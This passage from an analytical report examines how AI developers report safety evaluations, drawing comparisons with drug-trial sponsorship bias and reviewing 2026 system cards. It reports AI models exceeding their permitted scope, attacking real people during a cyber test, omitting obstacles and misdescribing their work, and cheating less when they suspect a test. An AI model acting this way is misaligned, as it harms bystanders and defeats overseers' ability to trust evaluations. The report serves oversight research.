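This argument comes from comparing the two situations, and nobody appears to have studied whether survey offices and AI developers differ in this way. The contrast is also imperfect, because a statistical office that has asked a question for twenty years may not want to learn that people misunderstand it.

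There is some evidence for the developers' half. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests, or to approve a model early so that it can launch on time. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed people who red-team generative AI in China. One of them, who worked for an outside contractor, recalled that his team had generated fake news of weather disasters. Managers first thought the stories might attract people to the product on social media, but later ordered the team to stop its attacks: "they were furious. They want the blue team to win." (The blue team defends the system.) This anecdote shows that hiring outsiders does not always prevent such pressure, though it cannot show how often the pressure occurs.

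The need to reassure can distort a report at several points, beginning with the choice of tests. Another of Ren's interviewees worked at a large social media company, where his team checked AI-generated comments against a fixed list of keywords and discussed nothing beyond the list. A report on that work could be accurate and still miss every harmful comment that contained none of the keywords.

Commercial motives can also encourage testing. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) studied how developers report on seven social effects of their models, including bias, privacy and environmental impact, and interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that build models. Sensitive content, such as hate speech, was the most consistently reported of the seven. One interviewee said that companies prioritise it heavily, and another explained that they fear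 for their reputations. Bias gets less attention, and the first interviewee said that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay." Companies seem to focus their testing on harms that would embarrass them, which are not always the most serious ones.

Developers can also leave tests unreported. An interviewee said that companies worried about looking bad on the environment "just don't report anything". Such omissions weaken the evidence from the tests that are published. Suppose an unsafe model passes a certain kind of test 30% of the time and a safe one passes 90% of the time. If the developer runs one test, a pass divides the odds that the model is unsafe by three. But suppose the developer runs five independent tests of this kind and publishes only one that the model passed. An unsafe model will pass at least one of the five 83% of the time (1 − 0.7^5), and a safe one almost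 always will, so the published pass lowers the odds by only about a sixth.

The model may also change between tests as developers repair it. There is nothing wrong with this, but results from an early version can then end up in a report on the released version. Experts interviewed by Staufer and colleagues said that the timing of an evaluation, and the versions evaluators receive along the way, often conflict with commercial pressure to release quickly. Ren and colleagues found that red-teaming often takes place just before public release, which leaves little time to repeat tests after a repair.

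Finally, the developer controls publication. It can usually also decide whether anyone else can test the model before release, because no general rule requires it to grant access.

### The case for letting developers test

*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) concludes that self-evaluation by developers is "structurally incapable of ensuring safety", and blames commercial incentives, evaluator bias and one-off testing. If "ensuring" means guaranteeing, this is true, but no outside test could guarantee safety either. One-off testing is also not limited to developers. The paper cites attackers who inserted malicious prompts into AI tools at more than ninety organisations during 2025. A single test before release would have missed these attacks, whether the developer or an independent evaluator ran it.

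Developers also have advantages over outsiders. They can test unfinished versions, switch safeguards off, look inside the model and repair what they find. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues conclude that only developers can report authoritatively on where the training data came from, what the model cost, what infrastructure it runs on and who did the data and moderation work. They found that just 8% of developers' reports mentioned this work, and that outsiders could supply almost none of the missing information.

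Although developers know their models best, *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that they have a limited ability to anticipate how their systems could cause harm in the outside world, whatever their incentives. It cites testing by the British and American government institutes, which found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Banning self-testing would therefore lose information, and so would relying on it alone. In practice, readers have to judge whether a developer's report reveals enough for them to allow for the conflict of interest.

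### Audit Cards: who tested, with what access, and who paid

Staufer and colleagues examined how fully 20 reports on leading AI models, published between 2023 and 2025, described the context of their evaluations. They scored each report on nine features, giving each feature 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account. Three features concern reasoning: justifications, assumptions and limitations. The other six are who the evaluators were, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, the integrity of the process (how the evaluators were chosen and paid, and any conflicts of interest), and how anyone reviewed the results.

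The scores measure reporting quality only. A report that admits nobody reviewed it, and explains why, can earn the full 2 points for review.

The average over all reports and features was 0.86, a little below "minimal". Thirteen of the reports came from developers and seven from outside evaluators: Apollo Research and METR, which both specialise in testing AI models, and the UK's AI Security Institute, which produced two of its reports with its US counterpart. The paper does not compare the two groups, but its published scores make the comparison possible. The table shows the features most relevant to self-testing.

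| Feature | All 20 reports | 13 developers' reports | 7 outside reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justifications | 1.10 | 0.92 | 1.43 |
| Limitations | 1.30 | 1.08 | 1.71 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Integrity | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Review | 1.10 | 0.92 | 1.43 |
| Average of all nine features | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

Outside evaluators' reports scored slightly higher overall than developers'. The two least complete reports, from Mistral and DeepSeek, scored 0.22 each, and without them the developers' average would rise to 0.91. The most complete report, Google's paper on Gemini 1.5, also came from a developer and scored 1.44. There are too few reports, and the scale is too coarse, to conclude from the overall gap that outsiders report better in general. The gap in reporting limitations is larger and fits the argument about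 assurance, since an outside evaluator loses less by admitting what a test could not establish.

Surprisingly, every outside report scored 0 for integrity. Three developers' reports scored 1, usually for describing the contracts of people who took the tests for comparison, and they included little about the evaluators themselves. Readers of a developer's report at least know who employed the testers, but readers of an outside report cannot assume anything about who chose or paid the evaluator, or whether a confidentiality agreement limited what it could publish. These questions matter even more when the evaluator works inside the company, as some did in 2026.

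The omissions may not be deliberate. An evaluation developer at one of the large AI companies told Staufer and colleagues that report writers leave out how evaluators were selected and trained, partly for lack of time and partly because they believe the technical details are enough to show quality.

Such a comparison also depends heavily on how the researchers find the reports. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues scored 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders, on a similar scale of 0 to 3. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. But the researchers found the outside studies by searching for each topic, so a study of bias was in the sample because it measured bias. They scored a developer's report on all seven topics whether or not it mentioned them. Much of the gap therefore comes from the method. Their finding that reporting declined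 over time at individual companies is more telling, because it compares each developer with itself. Meta, for example, reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for the most recent one in the study, so a lack of know-how cannot explain the decline.

### Evaluation Cards: settings, reporters and paired results

The other survey covers far more results in far less depth. Reuel and colleagues built Evaluation Cards, a format that collects published benchmark scores from many sources and flags what is missing. By June 2026 it held about 102,000 results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, contributed by 30 organisations.

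Its first measure is whether a result is reported with the basic settings someone would need to run the test again. For an ordinary benchmark, these are the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words, and the maximum length of the answer. Tests in which the model acts as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps, also require the software around the model, the evaluation's plan and the evaluation's limits. A result missing any required setting counts as incomplete.

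By this measure, 96.5% of 50,461 results were incomplete, where a result is one model's score on one metric of one benchmark. The maximum answer length was missing from 95.6% of results and the temperature from 93.9%. No agent test had its plan or its limits reported. Temperature and maximum length can both affect a safety result. A model that refuses a dangerous request at a low temperature may sometimes comply at a higher one, and a short limit can cut an answer off before the harmful part.

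This standard is easy to meet because it doesn't cover the exact prompt. It also applies to everyone's results, so the 96.5% figure isn't evidence against developers in particular.

For 98.2% of the 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark, only one party had published a result, and that party was often not the developer. Developers were the only source for 0.8% of combinations on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% on agent tests. The safety figure would not include a developer's private red-teaming or its unpublished test of biological knowledge, because the collection consists largely of public benchmarks, leaderboards and results from shared testing software.

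Disagreements between reported scores are visible only when more than one party has reported. Reuel and colleagues flagged scores that differed by more than 5% of the metric's range. Among groups of scores from several organisations for the same metric and model, 94 of 181 exceeded that limit, though the share was only 7.2% when counted over all combinations with more than one reporter. Three organisations published scores for GPT-5 on a mathematics test called MATH-500, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. Different settings are the likely cause, but readers can't confirm this because the settings are missing.

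The most direct comparison between developers and third parties uses 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both had reported. For each report, the researchers calculated what share of the two basic settings it gave. The average was 0.0% for developers and 16.6% for third parties. This comparison is fairer than one between all developers' results and all third parties' results, because both groups were reporting on the same models and benchmarks.

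The 180 pairs make up less than 0.4% of the combinations, and nobody chose them to be representative. A setting also counts as missing if the developer published it somewhere the collection did not capture. Many outside results come from testing software that presumably records the temperature automatically, whereas a developer's score may reach the collection as a bare number from a model report. Part of the gap may therefore reflect differences in tools more than in candour, though a reader still cannot repeat the test without the missing setting.

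"Third party" is also a broad label. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel reserve it for researchers who have no contract with the developer. They call contracted evaluators "second-party" and note grey areas along the whole range. Neither survey can show whether second-party reports resemble developers' reports or independent ones.

### What sponsorship does to drug trials

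Both surveys examine what reports contain, so they cannot show whether developers' results are biased. Testing for bias would require comparing many tests of the same thing by parties with and without a stake in the result. Medicine has such comparisons, because drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own drugs.

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, published in 2017, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials. The Cochrane paper's main figures are risk ratios. A risk ratio is the share of sponsored studies with some feature divided by the share of other studies with it.

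| Comparison of sponsored with other studies | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the sponsor's product | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |
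| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) | 13 |

If half of the independent studies favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of sponsored studies did. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions.

The reviewers found no difference between sponsored studies and the others in how they assigned patients, followed them up or selected outcomes to report. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who receives which treatment. The reviewers concluded that standard assessments of study quality could not explain the bias. A checklist may therefore fail to expose a developer's bias.

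*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared psychiatric trials of exactly the same drugs under different sponsors, to address the objection that companies might simply have better drugs to test. A drug still appeared substantially more effective when its manufacturer paid for the trial. In an example from the study reported by ScienceBlog, the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, Wyeth, but in only one of three other trials. Three trials are far too few to prove anything alone, so this example only illustrates the pattern, and the evidence for it has to come from the full study.

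Oostrom found that differences in how companies ran their trials, such as dosage and length, did not account for the effect. Publication bias, in which unfavourable trials are less likely to be published, did contribute, and registering trials in advance may help overcome it. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) reports that the Cochrane reviewers listed other sources of bias, including the framing of the question, the design, the analysis and "spin" in the conclusions.

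Publishing a study's protocol may not make its results any less likely to favour the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. The rate was 90% when the full protocol was available and 84% when it was not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These were the most cited trials, and successful trials probably attract more citations, so the rates are not typical.

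AI developers have similar incentives to drug companies and more control over their evaluations, since drug trials usually need outside doctors and patients. But most of the medical evidence concerns whether a product works. The row on harms is the closest match to a safety evaluation, and its evidence comes from four papers of very low quality and is compatible with bias in either direction. Sponsorship bias is therefore a good reason to suspect developers' safety results, but a poor basis for estimating how wrong they are.

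### Extra items for developers that test their own models

When the developer is the evaluator, it should disclose more than who employed and paid the testers, which was suggested earlier for every red-team report. The six items below are proposed additions to the ten categories for such a developer. Nobody has tried them as a set.

| Extra item | Category it would join | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
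| The planned tests, registered before they begin, with the results that would delay release | Research design | Choosing tests or standards to suit the results |
| The number of tests started, including any abandoned or unpublished, with reasons | Data collection | Unreported failures |
| For each result, how the tested version differs from the released one, and whether anyone repeated the test | Data collection | Old results attached to a new model |
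| Testers' stakes in the launch, such as shares, bonuses or a manager responsible for the release date, and the likely effect of each on the results | Strengths and limitations | Pressure that readers cannot see |
| Who could edit, delay or block the report, and what they changed | Report format | Control over publication |
| Which results an outside evaluator ran again, who picked them, and what differed | Data analysis | Errors that the developer has no reason to look for |

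Registration has the best support from medicine, though Oostrom claims only that it may be effective. It is hardly an established practice in AI. Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to a registered plan, but it was empty for all 635 benchmarks, perhaps partly because the field is new. Red-teamers can register the harms they will test for, the testers' hours, the grading rule and the stopping point, but not the attacks they will invent as they go.

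The item on stakes is modelled on *IBIB* (2026), which ranks eleven commercial AI systems. All its authors work for Iterate.ai, which competes with some of the systems' makers. The paper concedes that readers cannot check results from its private set of questions. It also lists its conflicts of interest and the direction in which each could be expected to push the scores. Stating the direction makes a disclosure more useful. If a report adds that its testers' shares in the company would favour counting borderline answers as safe, readers know to look at those answers.

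The idea of repeated runs comes from *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), which proposes that developers submit their settings and scores as an evidence package and that an independent evaluator rerun a 2% sample, covering every submitting organisation at least once per cycle. An evaluator checking a single model report would need to rerun a much larger share. If a report contains 50 results and 5 are wrong, a 2% sample is one result, which has a 10% chance of being a wrong one. A sample of ten would have a 69% chance of including at least one wrong result, and a sample of twenty would have a 93% chance. These figures assume that a second run always exposes an error and that the evaluator picks the results at random, so they don't apply if the developer picks them.

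The number of tests started is probably the most valuable item, because it would let readers recognise when a report presents only the one pass from five attempts. It is also the easiest item to falsify, and it needs a definition of "test", since an engineer who types three hostile prompts has arguably started one. A workable rule might count any test whose results went to someone involved in the release decision.

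### Faults that a completed checklist would miss

All these items rely on the developer to answer truthfully. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that even full disclosures are hard to verify, and note that other fields deal with fraud through formal scrutiny and occasional legal action. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that selective disclosure becomes harder to sustain when a developer's model card, usage policy and licence have to agree with one another. Comparing the three documents could expose a contradiction, but it would not reveal a failed test that the developer left out of all of them. Finding that test would take access to the company's own records or a tester willing to speak.

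An honest developer's report can also have faults that no checklist item would reveal. Testers who used weak attacks because they did not know of stronger ones would describe their method in full and believe it adequate. Testers who share a background may all overlook the same harm. *The Watchtower Imperative* observes that internal red teams consist mostly of adult technical professionals, who test for the failures that people like them can imagine. Such a team could complete every item without realising it had never considered how a lonely thirteen-year-old might use the model. A children's counsellor reading the report might notice this at once if it described the testers and the conversations they tried.

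## Two system cards of November 2026 read against the ten categories

Anthropic and OpenAI both released new leading models in November 2026, each with a system card. Anthropic's covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI's covers GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol.

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while Mythos is more permissive in those fields and organisations have to apply for access. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives benchmark scores with the safeguards on unless it notes otherwise, so readers need to know which version the testers used for each result in the card. The biology results discussed below are for Mythos, so they are weak evidence of what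 an ordinary Fable user could get.

The marks in the two tables below are this reference's interpretation. The Anthropic marks are based on passages of the card quoted by two bloggers. The OpenAI marks are based on the November announcement of GPT-6.2 and on September documents about its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. "Stated" means that a passage answers a category's main question, and "partly stated" means that it answers some of it. Because a quotation can't prove that a card omits something, the tables mark nothing as absent. A dash means that the passages do not show whether the card answers the question.

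### A biology exercise and an automated audit

Anthropic's test with people was a biology exercise. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the card's account of it. Sixteen participants worked on a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and another 16 worked on one about rare earths. They apparently had 16 hours. Graders scored the teams' reports for feasibility and on a composite scale.

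This evaluation measured what people could achieve with the model's help, not whether they could make it misbehave, so it was not red-teaming in the strict sense. It resembled cognitive interviewing in one respect, since the participants also told the researchers how the work had gone.

The automated test is one measure from Anthropic's audit of the model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes and criticises this measure. An investigator with interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, reviews the transcript of each conversation or task. A judge then scores from 1 to 10 how far the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect what it did.

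| Category | Biology exercise | Audit measure of test awareness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Research objectives | Partly stated: the results inform a decision about a risk threshold, CB-2 | Stated: whether the model "internally treats the situation as a test" and acts on it |
| 2. Research design | – | – |
| 3. Ethics | – | – |
| 4. Participant selection | Partly stated: 16 people per scenario; one team consisted of phage experts | Partly stated: Mythos 5.2 and three earlier Claude models |
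| 5. Data collection | Partly stated: a 16-hour task; teams reported "significant operational issues" | Partly stated: an investigator reviews each transcript with interpretability tools |
| 6. Data analysis | Partly stated: graders scored feasibility out of 10 and gave a composite score | Stated: the meaning of a score of 1, of 2 to 5, and of 6 or higher |
| 7. Findings | Partly stated: no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | Partly stated: 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher |
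| 8. Conclusions, implications, and discussion | Stated: strong at literature review, "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" | Partly stated: the earlier models scored 36%, 35% and 32% |
| 9. Strengths and limitations | Partly stated: some problems came from "specific product surfaces and tool use" | Partly stated: test awareness affects Anthropic's confidence in the model's safety |
| 10. Report format | – | – |

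The audit does best on data analysis because the card gives the cut-off score and its meaning. A score of 6 or higher requires evidence connecting the suspicion to "a concrete choice or action the model takes".

Scores below the cut-off are less clear. A score of 2 to 5 can mean either that the evidence of suspicion is weak or that the suspicion is present but not connected to anything the model does. The card reports only the share of transcripts scoring 6 or higher, so readers cannot tell how many of the other 57% showed no suspicion. This supports cheema's complaint that the card does not make clear how common test awareness is.

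For the biology exercise, the dash beside research design matters most. Neither bacteriophages nor rare earths sound like a weapon, so the scenarios were presumably harmless stand-ins for more dangerous work. Using stand-ins is a sensible way to protect participants and the public, but a reader needs to know why Anthropic thinks success at the harmless tasks predicts success at the dangerous ones. That explanation would answer the checklist's question about the basis for each design feature.

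### From the biology scores to the threshold

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, its second biological risk threshold. That decision drew on the card's overall judgement of the exercise, which was that the model is very good at supporting literature review and computational analysis but bad at judging novelty and the relative importance of technical details.

The graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. If a working day is eight hours, 15 days is 120 hours of work, which participants did in 16 hours. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said that they could not have finished in time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario. However, no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the model seems to save a lot of time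 in producing plans that would probably not work.

To understand how these figures led to the decision, a reader has to know which of them counts. If the decision rests on feasibility, a best score of 3 is reassuring, although less so if the threshold is 4 than if it is 8. If it rests on time saved, the large change from the previous model is less reassuring. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden improvement. He also writes that "We need clarity on what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold." Reed and colleagues found the same gap in all three of the 2025 reports they scored.

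The threshold can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for the development of novel biological and chemical weapons, which is probably the one at issue here. Readers can safely compare decisions about two models only if the report gives the version of the threshold that applied to each.

The figures also trace back to participants' survey answers, including the statement that a task would have been "impossible" without Mythos 5.2. Participants may have understood the survey question differently, a problem survey testers would recognise. One might have compared the model with having no AI at all, and another with using an older Claude model. The first comparison measures what AI in general adds and the second what this release adds, and the decision about CB-2 could depend on the difference. A few cognitive interviews would show how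 participants understood the question. The quoted passages do not include its wording, which belongs among the study documents in the checklist's last category.

The graders' estimate is similarly ambiguous, because 15 working days could refer to a team or one person, and to experts or novices. The rise from 8.4 days is better evidence than either figure alone if Anthropic gave both sets of graders the same instructions and similar submissions to judge.

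### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2

OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning how far a model does what its developer and users intend. They did worse on two tests, where they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Additional instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

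The result depends heavily on what counts as mentioning an obstacle. Suppose a user asks for a summary of this year's sales, but the spreadsheet is missing. The model writes a summary from last year's figures and adds that "some data was unavailable". A lenient grader would accept that as a mention, while a strict one would call it misleading. Readers need the grading rule, a few borderline cases and the number of tasks to interpret a rise in omissions.

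The instructions added in Codex to repair the omissions help people who use Codex, but customers who reach the model another way may not get them. As with safeguards, a report should give the omission rate with and without these instructions.

According to OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, the model gave safer answers than the older GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests "drawn from production and adversarial human red-teaming", where "production" means real use. OpenAI also says the model improved at handling unsafe requests without refusing more harmless ones, which matters because a model can look safe by refusing almost everything.

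This conclusion pools requests from two sources, so it does not show whether the improvement holds for the red-teamers' requests alone. The words "drawn from" also suggest that OpenAI tested the new model on requests that people had written earlier, perhaps while attacking other models. If so, nobody could revise a prompt after a refusal, and the test was closer to a benchmark than to red-teaming. Kim's testers, who improved by adapting wording that had already worked, might have found failures that such a test would miss.

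A third test, also automated, measured whether a model would go beyond what it was allowed to do when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI built it in response to an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The table gives marks for all three tests but leaves out ethics, data analysis and report format because the passages don't include enough information to mark them.

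| Category | Red-teaming requests, GPT-6 Astra | Obstacle tests, GPT-6.2 | Scope test, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Research objectives | Partly stated: safety in "higher-risk scenarios" | Stated: whether models mention what blocked their work | Stated: whether a model goes "beyond its intended scope" |
| 2. Research design | – | – | Partly stated: "informed by the Hugging Face incident" |
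| 4. Participant selection | Partly stated: requests from real use and red-teamers | Partly stated: GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol against GPT-6 Astra | Partly stated: GPT-6 Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 5. Data collection | – | – | Partly stated: GPT-5.6 Sol ran "without production safeguards" |
| 7. Findings | Partly stated: the newer model "responds more safely" | Partly stated: more omissions in two tests | Partly stated: 48% for the older model, 0% for the newer |
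| 8. Conclusions, implications, and discussion | Partly stated: better than GPT-5.6 Sol | Partly stated: instructions in Codex reduce omissions | Partly stated: supports calling GPT-6 Astra "our most aligned model" |
| 9. Strengths and limitations | – | – | Stated, for the alignment tests as a whole: finding no failures does not establish reliability |

OpenAI's main conclusion about GPT-6.2 is that the new models are about as well aligned as GPT-6 Astra, so a reader needs to know how well aligned GPT-6 Astra was. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model and supported this with the scope test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its permission 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did.

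The sentence reporting these figures makes clear that GPT-5.6 Sol ran without production safeguards, but not whether GPT-6 Astra did too. If only the newer model had them, some of the improvement could be due to the safeguards. The sentence also omits the number of cases. With no failures in 50 independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence; with 1,000 cases, the upper limit would be 0.3%. Either way the fall from 48% would be large, but a limit of 5.8% justifies much less trust in a model that works unsupervised than a limit of 0.3%.

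The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that OpenAI revised the alignment section six days after publication. The company clarified which tests it had built after training the model, and how its "honeypot" test, which tempts a model to misbehave, related to the training and to the Hugging Face incident. These details matter because a model trained on scenarios like the incident might pass a similar test and still overstep in an unfamiliar situation. OpenAI also wrote that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". That is the right caution for a score of 0%, but the announcement gives the score without it.

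### The extra items for self-testing developers

The last section proposed six extra items for developers that test their own models, the first being to register the planned tests and the results that would delay release. Registration would fix problems like Anthropic's unexplained threshold. OpenAI's disclosure of which tests it built after training addresses a different risk, because those tests cannot have been part of the training. But a developer choosing tests after training may already know how the model behaves, so a report would have to give the dates of both the test and the plan.

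A section of Anthropic's card written by an outside evaluator is a good example of the item on versions. METR (2026) dates its observations to 23 September, 47 days before the release, and identifies the model it tested as an early snapshot, so readers can see that the result does not come from the final model. They would need the same information for each of Anthropic's own tests.

METR also discloses that it was unpaid, that it wrote the first draft, that Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and that METR approved the final version. This answers most of the item on control over publication, but METR's note does not describe what Anthropic changed, so a reader could not tell whether an edit corrected a date or softened a conclusion. OpenAI's change log is better on this point because it summarises the changes, but it covers only those made after publication.

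The passages give no basis for marking the other three items, which are the number of tests started, the testers' stakes in the launch, and results from tests that an outside evaluator reran.

### When a model suspects a test

People in a cognitive interview know they are being tested and have agreed to it. This may change how they answer, but a researcher can at least assume that all of them know. A model often has no such information, so it may treat one task as a test and the next as real, and behave differently in each. The checklist has no question about this because cognitive interviews gave no reason to include one.

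To say that a model "suspects" a test means only that its output or internal activity represents the situation as a test. By Anthropic's measure, such suspicion affected a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the highest share among the four models compared. Using a looser criterion, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. According to Mowshowitz's review, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card also reports more signs of evaluation awareness in Astra.

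None of these figures shows how much the suspicion changes the results. cheema credits Anthropic with trying to measure test awareness and admitting that it affects the company's confidence, but objects that the card offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of its effect on behaviour. The objection is fair, because a model could suspect a test in every transcript and cause no difficulty if it behaved identically in real use. One that suspected a test in only a tenth of transcripts would be a serious problem if it behaved well only in those.

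A small outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task on which it tended to cheat, then told it in one added line that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference, with rates of 57% and 53%.

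The experiment took a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative. It used the added line that had seemed most revealing in earlier work, and plainly telling a model about a test is not the same as the model suspecting one itself. The two figures show that Fable 5.2's behaviour can depend on whether it is told about a test, but they cannot be used to correct Anthropic's results.

peralice also ran Fable 5.2 on an unfinished benchmark, where it cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next-best model, Opus 5.5. That looked like a large improvement in honesty. But Fable 5.2 did cheat on a separate programming task with exploitable flaws, which was not designed as a trap. Some of the runs marked as cheating in the benchmark had at first looked like grader errors, until a closer reading showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions. Without the full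 transcripts, an outside reader could not have made that correction.

A little arithmetic shows why the size of the effect matters. Let s be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, f₁ its failure rate in those runs and f₀ its failure rate in the others. The failure rate that the test measures is:

s × f₁ + (1 − s) × f₀

Suppose that a model fails in 2% of runs when it suspects a test (f₁) and in 10% when it doesn't (f₀). If it suspects a test in half of the runs, the measured failure rate is 6%. If it suspects one in 90% of runs, the measured rate is 2.8%, even though its behaviour in real use is the same. A developer could therefore compare two models that are equally dangerous in use and report that the newer one fails about half as often.

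Suspicion can also make behaviour worse. During a cyber evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation. In them, the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

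Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The July incident, in which the people were real and the model attacked anyway, is a good reason not to exclude such runs on the grounds that the model would have behaved better had it believed the harm was real. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model suspects a test, because it may not carry over to real use.

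These problems affect conclusions as well as single scores. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic still rates the risk from misalignment as "low" and describes that part of the card as an update to an earlier assessment. Anthropic's August report makes the underlying case in eight main claims and lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. Part of the case relies on the alignment assessment, which test awareness could distort. Other parts rely on experience with earlier models and on the expectation that safeguards would limit any harm, so the argument would be weaker without the behavioural tests but would still have some support.

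### What to record about suspicion

A report should state how the testers looked for signs that the model suspected a test, because these may appear in its answer, in its reasoning, or only in readings of its internal activity. The report should also give the share of runs with such signs for each test separately, since a figure for the whole audit can't be used to correct the result of a single test.

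The results themselves then need to be split. An invented report on whether a coding agent deletes files without permission might read:

> The agent deleted files without permission in 23 of 400 runs. It did so in 2 of the 120 runs where its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 21 of the other 280. We did not check whether the agent suspected a test without mentioning it. We then repeated all 400 tasks with an added sentence saying that they were a test, and the agent deleted files in 8. We excluded no runs.

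The overall failure rate is 5.8%, but it is 7.5% in the 280 runs where the agent didn't mention a test and 1.7% in the runs where it did. That gap alone is weak evidence that suspicion caused the difference, because the tasks that look artificial may also offer fewer reasons to delete anything. The repeated runs are better evidence, because the rate falls to 2% when the tasks stay the same and only one sentence changes. Even 7.5% could be too low for real use, because the agent may have been suspicious in some of the 280 runs without mentioning it.

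In the ten-category checklist, the method of detecting suspicion would go under data collection, any rule for excluding runs under data analysis, the split results under findings, and the likely effect on real use under limitations. Developers would need to run more tests, but splitting the results takes almost no extra work once they have marked the transcripts.

Fuller reports could make the problem worse if later models learn from them what tests look like. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, proposes that developers filter details of specific evaluations out of the training data of potentially dangerous models. Cam considers this technically feasible and is confident that it would help somewhat, but admits that the case rests heavily on intuition and conceptual argument. If filtering works, it would be better than leaving the details out of public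 reports, because people could still read them. However, the filter would also have to cover blog posts and news stories that repeat the details, and a developer can filter only the data for its own models.

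## Outside evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

An outside evaluator could check much of what readers of a developer's report must take on trust, but only with access to the developer's records. Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models for a short time. METR (2026), for example, had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in making this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, one that works inside the company it evaluates.

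### Pledges and signed terms

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every leading AI company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and committed Anthropic to doing so (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as finished models. In response, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to do the same.

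The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is less demanding. Companies that signed it pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, but they could do so without treating those outsiders like employees.

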